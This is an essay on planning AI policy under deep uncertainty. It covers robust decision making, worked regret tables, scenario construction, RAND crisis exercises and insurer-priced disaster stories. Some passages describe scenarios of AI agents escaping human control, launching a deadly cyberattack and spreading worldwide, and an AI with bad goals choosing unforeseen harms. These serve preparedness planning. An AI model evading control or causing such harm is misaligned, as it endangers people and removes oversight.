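DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to values that weigh all consequences everywhere. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) considers the pragmatic response that if the argument leaves people with no reason to choose anything, they may as well act as if it were wrong. The essay acknowledges DiGiovanni's reply that people still have other reasons to choose, such as honesty and compassion.

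An incomplete list of outcomes can be good enough for someone who cares about fewer things. Suppose a farmer whose land is worth 500 units has the same estimates as the conservationist, including a 10% chance of "something else", but cares only about the farm. The farmer can't lose more than 500, so releasing the moth is worth at least 60.3 − (0.1 × 500) = 10.3, whatever the unknown outcome turns out to be. Someone who cares about every ecosystem the moth might reach has no such limit on their losses.

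Altruists could try to get the same advantage by ignoring the effects they can't assess, an approach called "bracketing". A donor who pays for malaria nets might count the children saved and leave out any effect on human extinction. But there are different ways to group the effects, and they can favour different actions. One of the competition's prize-winning essays proposed asking how each person would fare and setting aside those whose prospects are unclear. In *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, one judge found this more persuasive than before but doubted that it would guide many decisions, because a donation seems to help some people in the far future and harm others. Ordinary morality also needs a way to deal with effects we can't assess. A judge quoted in *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition* observed that any plausible moral view includes some concern for consequences,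 such as a preference for saving two drowning children rather than one.

Nobody can say exactly how near in time an aim must be for us to compare ways of pursuing it. DiGiovanni is very confident that a minute of listening to music is better than a minute of torturing someone if only the effects within that minute count. When asked how far ahead the comparison breaks down, he said that one could in principle model longer and longer periods until it did, but that this is impossible in practice.

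A government that wants its citizens to survive the next twenty years avoids much of the difficulty about value, since their deaths would be a disaster whatever kind of AI caused them. But it can still overlook side effects. If a safety rule is expected to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, an overlooked effect that raises it by 0.2 points would make the rule harmful. Capping the possible loss, as the farmer could, doesn't help, because both effects change the chance of the same worst outcome. The government needs some reason to think the side effects are smaller than the intended effect. It may find one for a rule that requires companies to report accidents, since other industries have long had such rules. It will have much more trouble finding one for a plan to decide which country builds superintelligence first.

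## Is it better to prepare for many futures than to forecast one?

A government that can't list every side effect or agree on a probability can still ask how its plans would turn out in a wide range of futures. At RAND, Lempert and colleagues developed a method for this called robust decision making. It looks for a plan that performs acceptably across many modelled futures, even if it isn't the best plan in any of them.

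The method grew out of an argument about what computer models are for. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged the colleagues who ran its combat simulations to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions. Lempert answers that a model too unreliable for forecasting may still help people find out how a plan could fail.

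### How robust decision making works

Analysts and decision-makers start by listing the policies available, the uncertainties they can't control, the relationships that link policies and uncertainties to results, and the measures of success. Suppose a government is considering a two-year plan to train AI inspectors and pass emergency powers. The main uncertainties are λ and β, the exponents in the standard model of AI research. The relationship is the model, with AI doing all the research. The plan succeeds if the government finishes it before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

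The analysts then run the model for many values of λ and β and look for what the failures have in common. If efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, the plan fails whenever λ − β is above 0.27. In a real study with dozens of uncertainties, statistical software searches thousands of runs for a similarly short description of the failures.

Next, they try to improve the plan. If the government could finish in one year instead of two, the plan would fail only when λ − β was above 0.54. The central estimates of λ and β give a difference of 0.39, so the two-year plan would be too late and the one-year plan would be in time. They learn that speed matters more than anything else in the plan without anyone having to estimate the probability of an explosion.

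The analysts then add triggers for changing course. The government might recruit inspectors now, watch how fast efficiency is growing, and bring the emergency powers into force if efficiency starts doubling every three months. The analysts test the revised plan in the same way and search for new futures in which it fails.

An early study by Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together and neither. It used an agent-based model, which simulates individual decision-makers who follow their own rules and influence one another. Here they were producers who chose energy technologies and learned from earlier adopters. The researchers found 1,611 combinations of the model's 30 uncertain inputs that reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000. Their projections of emissions in the mid-21st century differed by up to a factor of ten, so matching the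 historical record did little to narrow the range of projections. Taxes alone did best if new technologies spread easily or climate change did little damage. Taxes and subsidies together did best in most other cases and nearly as well as the best option in the rest, and a computer search found no counterexamples.

System-dynamics models track totals, such as the number of trained inspectors, and the feedback loops and delays that change them. World3, the model behind *Limits to Growth*, was one. Researchers could use a system-dynamics model of AI governance to test whether the supply of inspectors would keep up with the number of AI systems. They could use an agent-based model to test whether companies would cut safety testing when a rival pulled ahead. With either kind, they can explore only the relationships that someone has put into the model.

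### Regret in three AI futures

Suppose a government can wait, commit its whole budget now, or act in stages by spending some now and the rest if AI progress speeds up. The payoffs below are invented. A policy's regret in a future is how far its payoff falls short of the best available payoff in that future. For example, waiting has a regret of 26 in the fast future, because it yields −20 and committing now would have yielded 6.

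| Policy | Slow AI | Medium AI | Fast AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 2 | −20 | 26 |
| Commit now | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Act in stages | 7 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

Acting in stages has the smallest maximum regret. It would tie with committing now if policies were compared only by their worst payoff, which is 0 for both.

Users of robust decision making often prefer a less cautious rule, which counts the futures in which a policy's regret stays within some limit. If the limit is 6, acting in stages passes in all three futures and each of the other policies passes in two. If the limit is 3, every policy passes in two, so the rule can't rank them.

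Suppose that only the slow and fast futures are possible, and that the fast one has probability p. The expected values are 10 − 30p for waiting, 6p for committing now and 7 − 7p for acting in stages. Acting in stages beats waiting if p is above 3/23, or about 0.13, and beats committing now if p is below 7/13, or about 0.54. Between those figures, acting in stages both maximises expected value and minimises the largest regret. Giving the medium future some probability strengthens the case for acting in stages.

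Acting in stages works well because the government can learn something before it spends the rest of the money. If it instead split its budget between waiting and committing now, and the payoffs averaged out, it would get 5, 3 and −7. Each of these is worse than the payoff from acting in stages in the same future. But the government has to notice the acceleration in time. If the warning comes late and acting in stages is worth −10 in the fast future, its largest regret rises to 16, and committing now becomes the option with the smallest maximum regret. The range of probabilities in which acting in stages has the highest expected value also shrinks, to between about 0.23 and 0.30.

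### Do probabilities come back in?

The main objection to robust planning is that it relies on unstated probabilities. For someone who gives the fast future a 5% chance, waiting has a higher expected value (8.5) than acting in stages (6.65). If they act in stages anyway to limit their regret, they are behaving as if the fast future were at least two and a half times as likely as they believe.

The choice of futures can matter just as much. Suppose an analyst adds a very fast future in which waiting is worth −100, acting in stages −20 and committing now 5. The maximum regret of acting in stages rises to 25, while that of committing now stays at 10, so the recommendation changes to committing now. An analyst who leaves this future out because it is far-fetched is judging its probability, but if every imaginable future is included, the most extreme ones determine the recommendation.

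A policy's regret also depends on which other policies are considered. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme worth −15, −5 and 17 in the original three futures. Its largest regret is 25, so the government wouldn't choose it under this rule. But it raises the best payoff in the fast future to 17, which increases the largest regret of acting in stages to 17 and that of committing now to 11. Under the rule, adding a programme that the government won't adopt therefore changes what it should do from acting in stages to committing now.

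Defenders of robust planning can accept that probabilities matter and reply that planners can work with much less precise ones. In the example, an official only has to judge whether the chance of a fast future is between 0.13 and 0.54. Robalino and Lempert likewise plotted which beliefs would favour each climate policy, so that people who disagreed about the future could see whether their disagreement affected the choice. This is a good defence, but an ordinary decision analyst could draw the same boundaries by varying the probabilities in an expected-value calculation. Robust planning differs mostly in presenting these boundaries as the main result instead of in an appendix.

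The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, defend robust satisficing, which means choosing a policy that does well enough over a wide range of possibilities. They consider whether its appeal tacitly depends on probabilities, and why anyone should settle for "good enough" rather than look for the most robust option. They support the rule with arguments from decision theory and voting theory. The comparison with voting can be illustrated by treating each modelled future as a voter that approves every policy that does well enough in it. The votes can be counted without knowing how probable each future is. But the analyst has to choose which futures to include, and listing five versions of the fast future and one of the slow future largely decides the result.

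### Choosing scenarios for AI

Scenario planners describe a few futures in detail, usually without giving them probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five AI scenarios, each with two endings, so that policymakers could test their plans against them. The scenarios in its *The future of AI* differ mainly in whether AI-automated research leads to rapid progress and whether one organisation or several control the most advanced systems.

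CFG started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone has found a reliable way to align very capable AI and whether at least 20 countries or regions have signed a binding safety agreement. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and asked outside experts to look for mistakes.

At this stage the team went back to using probabilities. It ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China unless AI could greatly speed up AI research, because it thought governments would otherwise be unlikely to make AI a security priority. Applied to all 512 combinations, that one judgement removes 128, or a quarter.

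The team also left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, but for a different reason. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though it didn't consider these futures unlikely. That is a reasonable way to look for dangers but a poor way to test a ban on such models, because a minister would see the harm the ban might prevent and overlook the futures in which it would do little except deprive people of useful technology.

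Scenarios also go out of date. CFG finished its research in April 2025, and in its "Plateau" scenario, AI progress levels off by late 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of that autumn. The scenario may still help planners think about a later slowdown, but they would have to rewrite its opening.

### RAND's advice on triggers

Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI with planning for a war over Taiwan. Military planners prepare for such a war because it is plausible and would be disastrous, without first agreeing on its probability. The usual argument for preparing early for AGI is that preparing too much does less harm than preparing too little. Sarma and colleagues point out that this argument could justify almost any amount of spending, and that people easily overlook the benefits lost when bad regulation prevents innovation. They recommend starting with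 investments that would be useful whenever AGI arrived, such as government experts who can test AI systems.

The timing of other policies should depend on their purpose. Governments should respond to dangerous capabilities as soon as someone demonstrates them, before a company releases the model. They can wait for evidence of job losses before expanding support for workers, but they need to set up the programmes in advance because legislation and administration take years. Sarma and colleagues concede that much of this preparation would come too late if AGI arrived within a few years, so even these investments don't do well in every future.

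They also want explicit triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI that can finish multi-week software projects by itself or that does more than half of AI research. The second trigger may not be far off. At Anthropic, the share of AI research that AI completed with only high-level supervision had reached 26% by August 2026. If that share kept rising as fast as it had since March, a government that waited for 50% would have only a few months between noticing the trend and the trigger being met.

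Sarma and colleagues nevertheless warn against automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams and reached the top of difficult benchmarks without causing dramatic changes in policy, and it is hard to know in advance what a milestone will mean. But officials can easily ignore a trigger that doesn't commit them to anything. One compromise would be to commit to a meeting and a deadline for a decision, but not to what the decision will be.

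In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to national strategy. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster and keeping its long-term options open over winning the race to AGI or slowing it down.

### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises let officials practise responding to one future at a time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council. They learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who did it. In the second round, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's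 control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' preferred responses depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack, and these responses were incompatible. They wanted to mobilise forces near Taiwan if China had attacked, but they needed China's help with containment if an AI had escaped human control. They therefore looked for what they called "no-regret" options, which would be useful regardless of who was behind the attack. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

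Those options aren't free of regret in the technical sense. If the government isolates a data centre that turns out to be safe, it needlessly harms the hospitals and banks that depend on it. Preparing in advance to isolate data centres comes closer to being useful in every case, because the larger losses occur only if the government uses the plan.

By autumn 2025, according to Girven, RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page now reports hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*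 (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to combine scenarios with probabilities. One group writes a detailed story about an AI disaster. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who decide what to charge for covering a risk, estimates how often such a disaster would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency adds the result to its estimate of the total risk, publishes it, and asks for another story.

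Carpenter and colleagues take the idea from American terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the weight of the explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. No such attack has happened. The government mainly asks for losses, however, and not for the probability of the attack, which is the harder of the two estimates they want from underwriters.

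Suppose the underwriters estimate that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would happen once in 500 years and cost $50 billion. That adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst with only a 20% chance of thinking of the attack would, on average, include just $20 million of that. Carpenter and colleagues prove that analysts who skip the exercise underestimate the risk in this way, but they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimates. If the true frequency were once in 50,000 years, the attack would add only $1 million a year. Accepting the underwriters' estimate would then overstate the expected loss by $99 million a year, while omitting the attack would understate it by only $1 million.

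Keeping the two groups apart is meant to prevent such exaggeration, since people who have just invented a frightening story may overrate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues also allow for random errors in the estimated losses. These errors average out over many stories, but a bias shared by all the underwriters would not.

The stories are also too detailed to price individually. The chance of a bomb at exactly that corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is almost zero, so underwriters have to price the whole class of attacks that the story represents. If the next story is about a bomb two streets away, the agency has to avoid counting the same risk twice.

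The method can at least add to the list of outcomes. But outcomes that no story describes still go unassessed, and a growing collection may make people too confident that it is complete. Publishing the stories could also help an attacker. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some private, partly because an AI system with bad goals might choose a form of harm that people hadn't prepared for.

### Evidence that planning improves decisions

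Robust decision making has the longest record of these methods, mostly in managing water and other natural resources. The parties that share the Colorado River used it to help agree on where their water supply was vulnerable. This is evidence that it can help people with opposing interests agree, which was one of Lempert's aims. It doesn't show that their decisions turned out better than they would have otherwise. Researchers have evaluated some of the method's tools in laboratories and in the field, and Lempert has called for much more of this work.

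The evidence is thinner for AI. Carpenter and colleagues offer a mathematical model but no trial of their method, and say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it's useful. CFG explains how it built its scenarios but doesn't test whether officials plan better after reading them. Smith and colleagues recorded what players wanted, not what would work. Of the 50 participants in their four exercises, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same exercise. RAND plans to repeat the scenario with players who already have some of the capabilities earlier players asked for, which would at least show whether those capabilities change what people do in the game.

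A stronger test would randomly assign officials to play an exercise or read a briefing, then give both groups a new crisis and have judges score their decisions without knowing which group made them. Planners could also go back to an old decision, apply robust decision making using only what people knew at the time, and see how the chosen plan would have done. Forecasters already have scoring rules to measure their performance, and planners can't claim a better record until they can measure theirs in a comparable way.

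### Hedging with ordinary probability

Ord gives much the same practical advice but still uses probabilities. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that well-informed people disagree too much about when transformative AI will arrive for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. Lempert sees such disagreement as a reason to avoid relying on one probability distribution, but Ord responds by widening his. It has a median of 2038 and gives an 80% chance of a wait of between 3 and 100 years.

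A single date hides most of the uncertainty in a forecast. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks is 2028, and his median is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance to dates after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood that distribution would sum it up as "no idea when", which is closer to the truth than "four years".

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If that counts as the fast future in the two-future example, acting in stages is worth 5.6, waiting 4 and committing now 1.2. Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, which also favours acting in stages. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such AI would almost certainly arrive by 2030. At a probability of 90%, committing now is worth 5.4 and acting in stages 0.7. The three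 forecasts concern somewhat different kinds of AI, but Ord and Kokotajlo can disagree about dates and still support the same policy.

Ord recommends that governments give early dates more weight in their plans than probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for them. Ordinary expected value supports this. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving soon, and a year's work on that case would do five times as much good if it happens as a year's work on the later case would do if AI arrives later, then work on the early case is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 0.8 for the later case. As the most useful projects for the early case are completed, work on the later case becomes relatively more valuable.

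Ord worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far in this direction. Writing a book takes about five years to have much effect, and founding a field of research can take longer. If a five-year project has a 1 in 5 chance of being too late, it keeps about 80% of its expected value, so it is better than a quick project if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when finished in time. Ord also advises that plans for a long wait should not rely on the details of today's politics, because by 2035 there may be different leading AI companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry and much more public anger about AI.

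Both approaches can therefore help a divided government, provided its ministers don't disagree too widely. If their estimates for the fast future run from 15% to 50%, they can act in stages without agreeing on a number. If the estimates run from 5% to 90%, each of the three policies is best by some minister's estimate, and the ministers will have to narrow their disagreement or accept a rule for deciding despite it.
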